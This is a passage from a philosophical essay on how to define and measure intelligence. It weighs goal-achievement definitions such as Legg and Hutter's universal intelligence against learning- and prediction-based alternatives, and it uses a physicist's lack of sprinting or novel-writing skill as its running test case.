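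One reason to give sprinting little weight is that the rules of athletics forbid nearly every method that thinking could discover. This is a better reason than saying that sprinting takes less intelligence, which would be circular because the definition is supposed to tell us what intelligence is. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* mentions that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, but that people have flown faster in machines they designed. Similarly, Witten could cover 100 metres quickly by car. He loses the race only because the rules require him to use his legs. This argument doesn't apply to novels, because novel-writing leaves plenty of room for thought.

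Giving equal weight to everything that could possibly happen would make a measure of intelligence useless. Suppose an agent has to predict two tosses of a coin. There are four possible sequences, and if they all count equally, every method of guessing gets an average of one toss right. Results of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems. Hibbard describes one for a set of finite environments that never return to an earlier state. If all environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent gets the same score. By that measure, Witten would be no more intelligent than a person who chose every action at random.

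*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, cites such theorems as evidence that no computable intelligence can do well in all environments. Legg and Hutter answer that the standard theorems don't apply to Υ, because it weights environments unequally. That is a good answer, but it means intelligence can differ between agents only if we favour some environments over others, such as those in which the past is a guide to the future.

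Even after we choose the weights, we need scores that mean the same thing in different domains. Philosophers call a concept multidimensional if it depends on several underlying qualities. Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* gives the example of democracy, which depends on a country's elections, courts, civil liberties and so on. Hedden and Nebel focus particularly on qualities measured on different types of scale. We can time sprinters in seconds, but judges of novels may be able to say only which of two books is better. Anyone who gives a person 0.30 for novels and 0.10 for sprinting has already decided how to convert both into the same units.

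### Counting domains as votes

One way to avoid units is to ignore the size of the differences and count only who does better in each domain. This can produce a circle:

| Domain | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Ann | Ben | Cara |
| Novel-writing | Ben | Cara | Ann |
| Sprinting | Cara | Ann | Ben |

Suppose Ann beats Ben in two of three domains, Ben beats Cara in two, and Cara beats Ann in two. If winning more domains made someone more intelligent, Ann would be more intelligent than Ben, Ben more intelligent than Cara, and Cara more intelligent than Ann, so none of them would be the most intelligent.

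The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains that he looked for a method of combining individual rankings into one overall ranking without circles. The method should rank one option above another whenever every individual does, rank any two options using only individuals' rankings of those two, and never let one individual decide everything. With at least three options and a finite number of individuals, no method meets all these conditions for every possible set of individual rankings.

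Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, applies this to Legg and Hutter's framework by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward there as the more intelligent, or calls them equal if they earn the same. If a single environment decided every election, the result would be useless, because any agent would tie with one that blindly produces the same list of actions in that environment, ignoring everything that happens.

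Alexander shows that voting rules without a dictator exist when there are infinitely many environments. But these rules rely on mathematical objects called free ultrafilters, and nobody can write down a concrete example of one. He also notes that Arrow's theorem might be avoidable, because it assumes voters can vote in every conceivable pattern and environments can't, but he thinks this gap would be hard to use.

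Weighted totals avoid Arrow's result because they include how much better one person is than another, which votes leave out. So the defender can get a workable total, but must choose both the weights and the units.

### Changing the reference machine

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, seems to avoid relying on anyone's opinion of physics or sport, since its weights come from computer science. Legg and Hutter hoped that basing the weights on computation would avoid defining intelligence in terms of a particular culture or species, and they listed objectivity among the measure's strengths.

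But the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest program for any environment, because the new machine can use a translation program. Still, a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and some weights can change much more than others. Legg and Hutter admit that a new reference machine can alter which of two agents is more intelligent, though they expected the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor if the reference machine was simple.

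Hibbard shows that the choice of reference machine can let one environment decide almost the entire total. He describes a machine that produces an environment of our choice when its program is the single digit 1. All other useful programs must begin with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment has a complexity of one bit, so its weight is one half. With a row of eleven zeros, all other environments together have a weight of less than one in two thousand. If the chosen environment is a 100-metre race, an agent's universal intelligence is almost exactly half its reward in that race, and an agent that earns no reward there scores close to zero however well it does elsewhere.

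Leike and Hutter reached an even stronger conclusion in 2015, although Hutter had helped create the measure. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. No computer could run AIXI, but Legg and Hutter treated it as the ideal of intelligence.

To give AIXI a low intelligence score, Leike and Hutter identify the first action it takes, then describe an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with that action and gives the full reward to any agent that starts differently. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

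Leike and Hutter can also make almost any agent score highly. Given any computable rule of behaviour, even doing nothing, they build a machine that puts most of the weight on an environment that cuts off all reward as soon as an agent departs from the rule. An agent that follows the rule then scores as close to the maximum as we like. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These machines are rigged, and nobody would choose one to compare real people. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to answer this by considering how easily machines can simulate one another, counting shorter translation programs as more likely. He hoped this would produce a stable ranking of machines, but the method has no stable result. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translations to and from a standard one, but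 then someone has to choose the standard.

Hibbard himself proposes using an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. This would be a sensible choice, and it would certainly not give sprinting half the weight. But he defends it by appealing to the world we live in and the intuitions we have developed there. The theorems don't rule out good reasons to prefer one set of weights to another, but those reasons have to come from outside the mathematics.

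### Giving up the single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the search for correct weights is hopeless. They still define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments "through the use of information", and add that intelligence is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they reject the assumption that we can place all intelligent beings on one line from less to more intelligent.

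Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask us to imagine a complete list of mental tasks, a weight for each task and a formula that combines the results. The formula might be more complex than a weighted sum, so that serious incompetence at an important task sharply lowers the total. Suppose "Model X" gives some system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They conclude that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions, and that no single number can represent it without being arbitrary.

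They also object to using typical human abilities as the standard. Apes are bad at spelling but presumably have general intelligence. Seeing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Some people have one extraordinary skill alongside marked difficulties elsewhere. Calendrical savants, for example, can instantly name the day of the week for any date over decades or even centuries.

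This view removes much of the force of the dilemma about Witten, because it has no overall total that his novels or his running could lower. To call him supremely intelligent, we have to say which goals and environments we mean, and in his case they are those of mathematical physics. If he couldn't write a good novel however hard he tried, he would have little intelligence with respect to novel-writing. That sounds strange, but it only means that he would have no gift for fiction, which is not absurd.

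However, the view doesn't help with the faster twin. He sprints faster than Witten and is at least as good at everything else, so we can compare the two without any weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's phrase "through the use of information" may exclude the twin's advantage, since the twin uses no more information than Witten does. But the twin does use some information when he races, and he achieves more with it, so the phrase excludes his advantage only if it counts just what the information contributes. That restriction is the same as McCarthy's. It would still count coordination, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept that, because they include grasping an object with five fingers among the capacities that require intelligence.

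### Comparisons without a single ranking

Their view is harder to accept the more comparisons it makes us give up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to avoid judgments about which type of entity is "actually smarter and by how much". Taken strictly, this would prevent us from saying that Witten is more intelligent than a chess program, and few people would accept that restriction. But they also say that chess machines have much more limited capacities than people by almost any plausible standard of narrowness, which suggests that some overall comparisons don't depend on an arbitrary choice.

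In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden offer a way to understand this, with health as one example. Suppose Bill has excellent muscles and bones but a mediocre heart. Suzy's muscles and bones are somewhat worse than his, and we imagine versions of her with better and better hearts. The first version is clearly less healthy than Bill, and the last is clearly at least as healthy. For some versions in between, we can't say whether she is at least as healthy as Bill, because there are several acceptable ways to weigh hearts against bones and they give different answers.

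D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that "healthier" is often vague. A vague word can still have meaning, and doctors still compare patients even though some comparisons are unclear. Other philosophers think that in the unclear cases neither person is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that one person is at least as healthy as the other, even though there may be no fact about which, but their theory allows both views.

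If "more intelligent" works like "healthier", Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no uniquely correct scale, but it doesn't follow that ranking is always arbitrary. Small changes in the weights reverse the order of the specialist and the generalist in the example, so that case is unclear. The specialist is easier to compare with an ordinary person who scores 0.40 in mathematics, 0.40 in physics, 0.30 in novel-writing and 0.50 in sprinting. If the other three domains have equal weights, the specialist is ahead unless sprinting has more than about 47% of the total weight. Hibbard's rigged machine gives a race that much weight, but no sensible judge of intelligence would. So we can say that the specialist is more intelligent than the ordinary person without knowing the exact weights.

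Accepting many weightings would still mean giving up the single scale Legg and Hutter wanted. They wanted researchers to be able to compare any two agents, and so tell whether a new algorithm was an improvement. With many weightings, researchers could do this only in clear cases or for a particular purpose. A physics department could still rank job applicants, because the job determines which abilities matter, but it couldn't use that ranking to say who is more intelligent in general.

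For humans, the loss may be small. If people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, most reasonable weightings will rank people in roughly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly accept this reasoning, since they say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. But they believe that human abilities are only loosely related, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have separate intellectual capacities rather than one general one.

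Anyone who rejects overall rankings of intelligence must also give up part of the case against the definition. The sprinting objection assumes that Witten is supremely intelligent in general, and that premise has no clear meaning without an overall ranking. The question that led Patel to doubt his definition, whether Donald Trump is the most intelligent person in the world, would also have no clear meaning unless the questioner specified which goals they had in mind.

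## Definitions based on learning or prediction

Some critics would replace the goal-achievement definition rather than adjust its weights or exclude the body from it. They argue that an agent's achievements are at best a sign of its intelligence, because they depend partly on what it already knows and how long it has practised. Most of their alternatives define intelligence as some kind of ability to learn, and a few define it as the ability to predict. To answer the sprinting objection, a new definition has to give sensible results for Witten as a sprinter and as a novelist, without relying on an arbitrary list of tasks.

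### How long a learner has

The shortest alternative is Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity". By this standard, it doesn't matter that Witten has written no novels, as long as he could learn to. But a man whose muscles respond well to exercise would count as more intelligent than one whose muscles don't, because getting faster through training is also acquiring a capacity.

The definition also has an odd consequence for people who can no longer learn. Suppose a great mathematician lost the ability to retain new facts, as the patient H.M. did. She could still prove a difficult theorem in an afternoon, but she would forget it by the next day. By Woodrow's definition, she would have lost most of her intelligence, though many people would say she had lost only her memory. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon avoided this result by counting both "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed"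 as intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply by asking whether a library is intelligent because it contains a lot of knowledge.

Legg and Hutter think the underlying disagreement is about time. We could require an agent to succeed at once, after a short period of learning, or eventually. They compare two agents that can earn up to one point per round. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The second averages 0.2 while it explores for 80 rounds, then earns 1.0 in every round after that.

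| Rounds played | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

The first agent is ahead until round 640, and the second is ahead from then on. Novelists can differ in the same way. One person might write a competent thriller after a year of practice, while another writes bad drafts for twenty years and then produces a masterpiece.

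So a definition of intelligence as fast learning must also specify the standard to be reached, because the standard can change which agent gets there first. The first agent reaches 0.9 per round almost immediately and the second needs 80 rounds, but only the second ever reaches 0.95.

One solution is to make later rewards count for less. If a reward loses 5% of its value with each round of delay, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this because any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They instead let each environment determine how its rewards are spread over time, provided that the total never exceeds 1.

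Universal intelligence has no single time limit. Writing a novel within a year and writing one within a lifetime would be separate environments, and an agent's score would include both. This avoids choosing one arbitrary deadline, but how much each deadline matters then depends on the weights of the environments.

### Learning with little knowledge and little practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, develops the idea of intelligence as learning in much more detail. He argues that skill is a poor guide to a machine's intelligence because designers can produce it by building the answers into a program, or by training the program on so many examples that it rarely meets anything new. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could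 play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, however, so Chollet thinks we can safely infer that a strong human player is good at learning. Nobody is born knowing modern physics either, so by the same reasoning Witten's work is excellent evidence of his intelligence, even if the work and the intelligence are different things.

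Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the test was from the practice. In simplified notation, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × Σ p(C) × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- Value is how much the tester cares about the task.
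- Skill is the level of performance the learner has to reach.
- C is a curriculum, meaning a particular course of practice and feedback that brings the learner to that level. p(C) is the probability that the learner goes through it, and Σ means that we add up the results for all such curricula.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the learner already has at the start.
- Experience is the amount of new and relevant information the learner receives during practice.
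- Difficulty is the share of the solution that would still be missing if someone had the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest method that works perfectly in practice.

The last three are fractions of the same quantity: the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

Chollet illustrates difficulty with an example in which a learner must label numbers "true" or "false". During practice, the learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The test number is −0.1, which is also true, so the rule fails. A learner who remembered both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have answered correctly. Doing well on the test therefore takes more than finding the simplest rule that fits the practice examples.

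The next table gives invented numbers for three students who are all certain to reach the same skill level. A student's score for the task is proportional to the value in the last column.

| Student | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Learns slowly | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Knew most of it already | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

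The third student needs no more practice than the first but gets a much lower score, because they had little left to work out. The formula thus avoids giving credit for skill that someone didn't have to work out themselves.

This definition handles physical advantages fairly well. Experience includes only information, so months spent building muscle do not count as experience unless the runner learns something from them. The learner produces a program that chooses responses, and the task assigns the score. If the same program produces a faster 100-metre time in a champion's body, the difference can be attributed to the task. As with universal intelligence, the mathematics is more precise than the short verbal version, by which someone with a champion's legs would ordinarily seem to acquire the skill of sprinting very efficiently.

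The formula deals less well with a learner's interest. Chollet assumes that the learner is trying to become skilled and writes that he does not "attempt to model why". But the formula gives a lower score to a learner who is less likely to complete a successful curriculum. If Witten were likely to abandon a writing course out of boredom, he would score lower than an equally gifted student who enjoyed it. To avoid this, we have to ask how well he would learn if he wanted to, which is the conditional reading again.

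The choice of tasks is also open. Chollet calls the relative value of different sets of tasks "entirely subjective", and recommends using tasks that matter to humans. Sprinting is hard to exclude on that basis, since he remarks, as a caricature, that human bodies evolved for running on the savanna. He mentions the 100 metres as a test of physical fitness, which he treats as a separate concept with a similar structure. This classification is sensible, but nothing in the formula requires it, so a tester has to know beforehand that sprinting belongs with fitness and not with intelligence.

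Chollet's rules for fair comparisons create a different difficulty, because they allow two learners to be compared only at a level of skill both can reach. The rules exclude world-class sprinting from any comparison between Witten and an ordinary person, and also writing a great novel if either of them could never do it. But they exclude world-class physics too. We could compare how quickly Witten and an ordinary student learned undergraduate mechanics, but not the work that made him famous. A second version of Chollet's formula uses the highest level each learner could reach, which would give Witten credit for that work but also bring back the question of how far his potential extends in other fields.

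Innate talent is also hard to classify. If Witten was born with an unusual feel for geometry, Chollet's definition could treat it as prior knowledge, which lowers Witten's score, or as part of how he learns, which counts as intelligence itself. Chollet accepts that the line between the two is subjective, because knowing things makes it easier to learn more.

### Specialists and adaptable learners

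In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues go further and deny that humans have general intelligence. They think our intelligence seems general to us because we can't see what we are unable to do. For example, they conclude that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is brilliant by human standards but not objectively good at chess, because ordinary computers can play much better.

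They also argue that specialisation is the normal result of limited resources. An organism suited to many environments is rarely best suited to any one of them, and a system that divides its capacity among unrelated tasks tends to lose to one that concentrates on a single task. They therefore think that the AI that works out the shapes of proteins should not also fold laundry.

On this view, we should expect Witten not to be a novelist. Years spent on fiction would have taken time from physics, and he might have ended up mediocre at both. This explains his career well, but it doesn't measure his intelligence. To measure intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose looking at how quickly an agent acquires new skills. They offer this as a way to judge progress in AI, not as a theory of human differences, so applying it to Witten goes beyond its original purpose.

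Witten might not do well. A person can learn new mathematics extraordinarily quickly and everything else slowly, and the more he specialises, the less practice he gets at learning other things. Goldfeder and colleagues admire both specialisation and adaptability, but a measure that covers many skills will tend to favour adaptable generalists.

Goldfeder and colleagues try to limit the tasks to those that have "utility", which would exclude countless pointless ones. But they leave utility undefined, and say that their argument doesn't depend on whether it means economic value, social agreement or something else. The meaning does matter for the sprinting example, because if utility meant economic value, sprinting would count just as writing novels would, since champion sprinters and successful novelists both earn money. They also criticise a definition of general AI by Demis Hassabis, the head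 of Google DeepMind, because it covers only "cognitive tasks" and seems to leave out physical ones such as locomotion, so their own proposal is more exposed to the sprinting example than his.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main objection to Legg and Hutter's definition is that no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. This is true, and it matters to them because they want a target for AI research that can be reached. But the definition can still be used to measure intelligence, since we can compare Witten with his neighbour without either of them getting a perfect score.

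Hassabis and Elon Musk object that people who deny that human intelligence is general are confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

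A definition used to compare people should include limits on time, memory and data. Without them, Witten could learn to write any novel, but so could anyone else. That ability might still be a good reason to call the human species general, but it can't explain why one person is more intelligent than another.

### Efficiency and the clever rat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, defends "efficient cross-domain optimization" as the meaning of intelligence in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Optimization here means steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers, and "efficient" means doing so without using excessive resources. "Cross-domain" excludes a chess program that can do nothing else.

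Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* explains how to measure the first part. We rank the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller the fraction, the more impressive the result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later essay that compares several such measures, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. Halving the possibilities twice leaves a quarter, so the agent has exerted two bits of optimization power.

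The measure ranks outcomes by the agent's own preferences, so running slowly doesn't lower Witten's score if he doesn't care how fast he runs. It also improves on counting whether people achieve their own goals. The man who wants only to drink tea in his garden gets few bits for succeeding, because a great many possible mornings would satisfy him. But he would get equally few if he were a genius, so a low score can reflect modest wishes rather than low intelligence.

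A small target can be easy to hit. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared two goals for filling a file with ten million binary digits. The first is to make all the digits the same. Only two files qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to encode a pleasant song. Many more files qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although writing a song is much harder.

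Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because we immediately see a short program for it. It would be harder for a mind that had to try files at random. He added that it is more natural to judge an agent on many problems than on one. The second point is more helpful, because an agent that can only repeat a letter will fail at nearly everything else. But judging an agent on many problems requires someone to choose them.

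Readers also pointed out that rich and powerful people can bring about unlikely outcomes. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what separates intelligence from wealth and power, and Yudkowsky proposed taking resources into account. If fast legs are a resource, the twin who has them gets better results than Witten but also uses more resources, so he isn't necessarily more intelligent.

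The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He suggested using a production function, which describes how a system's output on a particular task depends on each of its inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, partly because many of the inputs and outputs of thinking have no common unit. For example, he asked how much resource he uses when he writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories.

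But Yudkowsky conceded that his own division was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the two minds may not be equally well designed. He concluded that he might have to settle for ranking minds by how well they do with the same resources, even if this left some pairs unranked. Comparing two decision-makers in the same body applies the same principle, and it doesn't require dividing by a measure of their physical abilities.

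Legg and Hutter don't want efficiency in the definition. They call limits on computing resources "either superfluous, or wrong". If such limits are unavoidable, every agent already faces them and the definition needn't mention them. If they are avoidable and someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter make the same point with a rat that has human-level abilities and a tiny brain. They still want AI researchers to pursue efficiency, which they treat as the amount of intelligence a system gets from its resources.

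The rat is a convincing example, but Yudkowsky gives one that supports the opposite view. Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains, which no human engineer could have designed from nothing. Yet it took 3.85 billion years and roughly 10⁴⁴ experiments, and he thinks human engineers with the same opportunities would have done far better. A definition that left out those opportunities might rank natural selection above every engineer.

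The two examples involve different resources: the rat uses little brain tissue, while natural selection uses a great deal of time and many trials. We can therefore disregard the size of a brain and still care how much experience it needs. Legg and Hutter say that their measure already does this, because it tests how quickly an agent learns from past data. For instance, in the environment that rewards an agent for switching between "up" and "down", the reward halves every round, so an agent that takes ten rounds to notice the pattern has missed all but about a thousandth of the available reward. Slow learners lose less in environments that give rewards later.

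This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace universal intelligence because it ignores learning. It is less effective against Chollet, because an agent could score highly in the same environment without learning anything, if its designer had programmed it to switch from the start. Legg and Hutter don't mind where an agent's success comes from. Chollet does, which is why he subtracts nothing for a large brain but lowers the score of an agent that begins with the answer. (He mentions computing time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include for particular purposes.)

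Yudkowsky also gives a test that applies almost directly to Witten. He says that we shouldn't call something highly intelligent if it couldn't build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands". These conditions exclude failures caused by a lack of interest or by the body. Witten might sprint quite well if he wanted to race and had a champion's legs. He already has the physical ability to write a novel, so if he wanted to write a good one and still couldn't, that failure would count against his intelligence under this test.

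### Predicting without acting

A definition based on prediction seems to make physical ability irrelevant. The second reader of Patel's essay proposed judging intelligence by how well someone predicts outcomes from past experience. This reader could say that Witten and his faster twin are equally intelligent because their legs don't affect their predictions. Witten wouldn't need to race a champion, or want to, in order to predict correctly that he would lose.

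Chen reviews six kinds of definition and finds that prediction explains a great deal and is practical to test. For instance, a tester can ask which letter comes next in the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m). That question comes from the C-Test, in which the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo used a mathematical measure of complexity to grade such puzzles. The test has given intuitively reasonable results for people.

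Definitions based on prediction still require a choice of tasks, however, because someone must choose which predictions to count. Another proposed test measures how well a machine can predict the text of an encyclopedia. As Legg and Hutter point out, a young child knows a lot about how to deal with the world, but very little of that knowledge would help with an encyclopedia. Witten might be superb at predicting how particles behave and ordinary at predicting how his neighbours behave, while a novelist might be the reverse. To say which of them predicts better overall, we would have to decide how much each kind of prediction counts.

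It is also unclear whether someone who predicts well but never acts is intelligent. Legg and Hutter criticise the C-Test because test-takers only observe a pattern and can't influence what happens next. They write that success in the real world requires more than being "an insightful spectator".

Suppose a woman forecasts wars, elections and storms better than anyone else, but never acts on her forecasts. If she is paralysed, nobody would call her unintelligent for failing to act. If she enjoys forecasting but doesn't want to act on it, she resembles the slow runner who doesn't care about winning, and on the conditional reading she gets full credit for what she would do if she did care. Legg and Hutter's remark is therefore fair to her only if it is about what she could do rather than what she does.

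A third possibility is that she tries to use her forecasts and fails. In many activities there are far too many choices to consider, even for someone who can predict how each one would turn out. For example, a critic might be able to read any manuscript and predict exactly how readers will respond. In principle, the critic could write a masterpiece by going through every possible manuscript and choosing the one with the best predicted response. But even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ ways to fill a page of 100 words, so the critic could judge novels perfectly and still be unable to write one.

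Prediction is therefore not enough for intelligence. An intelligent agent also has to think of options worth evaluating. A novelist does this throughout a book, and a theoretical physicist has to come up with a theory before anyone can test its predictions.

Chen agrees that prediction alone doesn't explain how people act or benefit. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. He calls the second ability "gainability". He also distinguishes spontaneous predictions from reactive ones, and argues that the hypothesis can explain creativity, learning and planning.

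Adding gainability deals with the forecaster who can't use what she knows, but it makes intelligence depend on physical ability again. Witten and his faster twin might both predict that a bus is about to leave, but only the twin would be quick enough to catch it, so the twin benefits more from the same prediction because of his legs. Similarly, the superhuman robot helps its operator benefit from predictions without making the operator more intelligent. Gainability would have to include only what the mind contributes, much as McCarthy counted only the computational part of achieving goals.

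### Whether a replacement is needed

The table shows how each definition applies to the features of the Witten example that were problems for the original definition. The third column compares Witten with his faster twin.

| Definition | Witten's lack of interest | Faster twin | Tasks that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to acquire capacity | Harmless, if he could learn | More intelligent | Unspecified |
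| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Harmful if he might give up | Equal in the formula, but not clearly in words | The tester chooses |
| Speed of learning useful tasks | Unclear | More intelligent, if sprinting is useful | Depends on "utility" |
| Efficient cross-domain optimization | Harmless, unless he wants very little | Equal, if legs are a resource | Unspecified |
| Prediction | Harmless | Equal | Depends on which predictions matter |
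| Prediction and gainability | Harmless, if gainability is an ability | More intelligent, unless only the mind counts | Depends on which predictions and benefits matter |

None of these definitions removes the need to choose tasks. Those that account well for differences in interest refer to the agent's own preferences or to what it could do, and most of those that account well for differences in physical ability treat the body as separate from the mind. A defender of the goal-achievement definition can do both without giving it up. Adding Yudkowsky's condition about wanting to do the task and having hands would be enough to handle the sprinting example.

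There are better reasons than the sprinting example to prefer a definition based on learning. Such a definition explains why a program full of ready-made answers seems less intelligent than a student who works them out. It would also have us judge Witten as a novelist mainly by how much he improved once he had a reason to practise. His lack of published fiction would be almost no evidence.

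## How far interest and training could take a specialist

The reader of Patel's essay found it obviously absurd that only a lack of interest keeps Witten from being a world-class sprinter or novelist, but well-known psychologists have believed something similar. *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) quotes Edward Thorndike, who wrote in 1912 that "we stay far below our own possibilities in almost everything that we do" and blamed a lack of training or zeal. In 1930 John Watson guaranteed that he could train any randomly chosen infant to become any kind of specialist.

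The modern form of this belief comes from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who studied "deliberate practice", meaning activities that a teacher, coach or performer designs specifically to improve a skill. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked musicians to estimate how long they had practised. The best violinists averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones fewer than 8,000 and the least accomplished group fewer than 5,000. *You can't teach speed* (Lombardo and Deaner, 2014) tests a strong version of the theory, which holds that about ten years of deliberate practice will make any healthy person an expert in any field, except where success depends on height or body size. If that were true, Witten might have lacked only the interest.

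### Sprinters before their first coach

Lombardo and Deaner chose sprinting because children race each other long before anyone trains them, and most children know who is the fastest in their class. With chess, nobody can tell how good a child is until she has learned the rules.

In their first study, Lombardo and Deaner used biographies of 15 Olympic champions at 100 or 200 metres, eight of them women, from Jesse Owens to Usain Bolt. They found that the biographies described all 15 as exceptionally fast before or at the start of formal training. Half needed three years of training or less to reach their first Olympics or World Championships. Several had attracted attention while doing something else, such as Wilma Rudolph, whom coaches noticed playing basketball. Evelyn Ashford beat her school's star football player in a race before she had trained at all. By his own account and others',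 Bolt's lack of interest in training exasperated his coaches.

The second study covered the 20 fastest American men in history over 100 metres. Lombardo and Deaner found information about the early years of 12 of them, and all 12 had stood out for their speed. These men took longer to reach world class, with a median of 7.5 years. For the 19 men with available data, best times improved by an average of only 3.3% after age 19.

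Because biographers like stories about born champions, the third study was an anonymous survey of students who had qualified for the 2012 American college championships. Twenty sprinters replied, along with a comparison group of 44 shot, discus and javelin throwers. Ninety per cent of the sprinters remembered being faster than other children between the ages of six and ten. The throwers remembered less speed but more strength and better throwing, which suggests that the sprinters had not simply been good at every sport. Fifteen sprinters who had not trained seriously before their first high school season reported times from that season. All 27 of their times were faster than an estimated 95% of their age group, and seven of the 15 had at least one time in roughly the fastest 1%.

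The gap between a typical boy and an Olympic sprinter matters more for Witten than any of these percentages. Lombardo and Deaner estimate that a typical 15-year-old boy runs 100 metres in about 15.4 seconds. The qualifying standard for the 2012 Olympics was 10.18 seconds, about a third less. The four men in the survey who gave both a first-season time and a lifetime best had improved by 3% to 7%. A boy who has never trained could probably improve more than they did, but nothing in the three studies suggests that he could cut his time by a third.

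Only 20 of the 144 sprinters Lombardo and Deaner contacted took part. Most of this evidence relies on memory, and some memories were probably wrong. One woman recalled first-season bests of over 15 seconds for 100 metres and under 28 seconds for 200, which would mean she ran the longer race at a faster pace.

The claim that no biography described an unexceptional start is also open to challenge. In *"non talented" athletes*, a comment on the paper, Aharoni quotes Carl Lewis's own book, where Lewis remembers thinking he was the untalented one in his family. At 13 he long-jumped 5.77 metres, when the best in the world for his age was 7.02, but by 20 he was the best in the world. This is a fair correction to the wording, but a weak counterexample. Aharoni's figures are for jumping, not sprinting, and a boy can be far behind the best 13-year-old in the world, or his own siblings, and still be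 much faster than his classmates.

A more serious limitation is that the studies use biographies of sprinters, which leave out people who never took up sprinting, so they can't show how many very fast children preferred something else. Such people must exist, because Lombardo and Deaner found two men, Dave Sime and Delano Meriwether, who began formal sprint training as adults and reached world class within a year. Something similar can happen when sprinters change sports. Selectors picked an Australian woman for skeleton, a sledding sport, because of her speed over 30 metres, and she reached world class after ten weeks of training for it. Before somebody suggested skeleton to her, roughly the only reason she wasn't a world-class competitor was that she had never taken it up.

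The statement that the reader of Patel's essay thought absurd is true of some people, but very unlikely to be true of Witten. If we know nothing about how fast he was as a boy, there is a one in twenty chance that he was in the fastest 5%, and most boys that fast could never reach an Olympic final.

### How much practice explains

Macnamara and colleagues combined 34 studies across many sports to compare how much people had practised with how well they performed. The 2,765 participants ranged from recreational athletes to Olympic champions. The average correlation was 0.43, so differences in practice accounted for 18% of the differences in performance. Among athletes at national level or higher, the figure was 1%. Better athletes had started their sport no earlier than weaker ones.

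In an earlier review of several fields, Macnamara and two colleagues found that practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games such as chess, 21% in music, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions.

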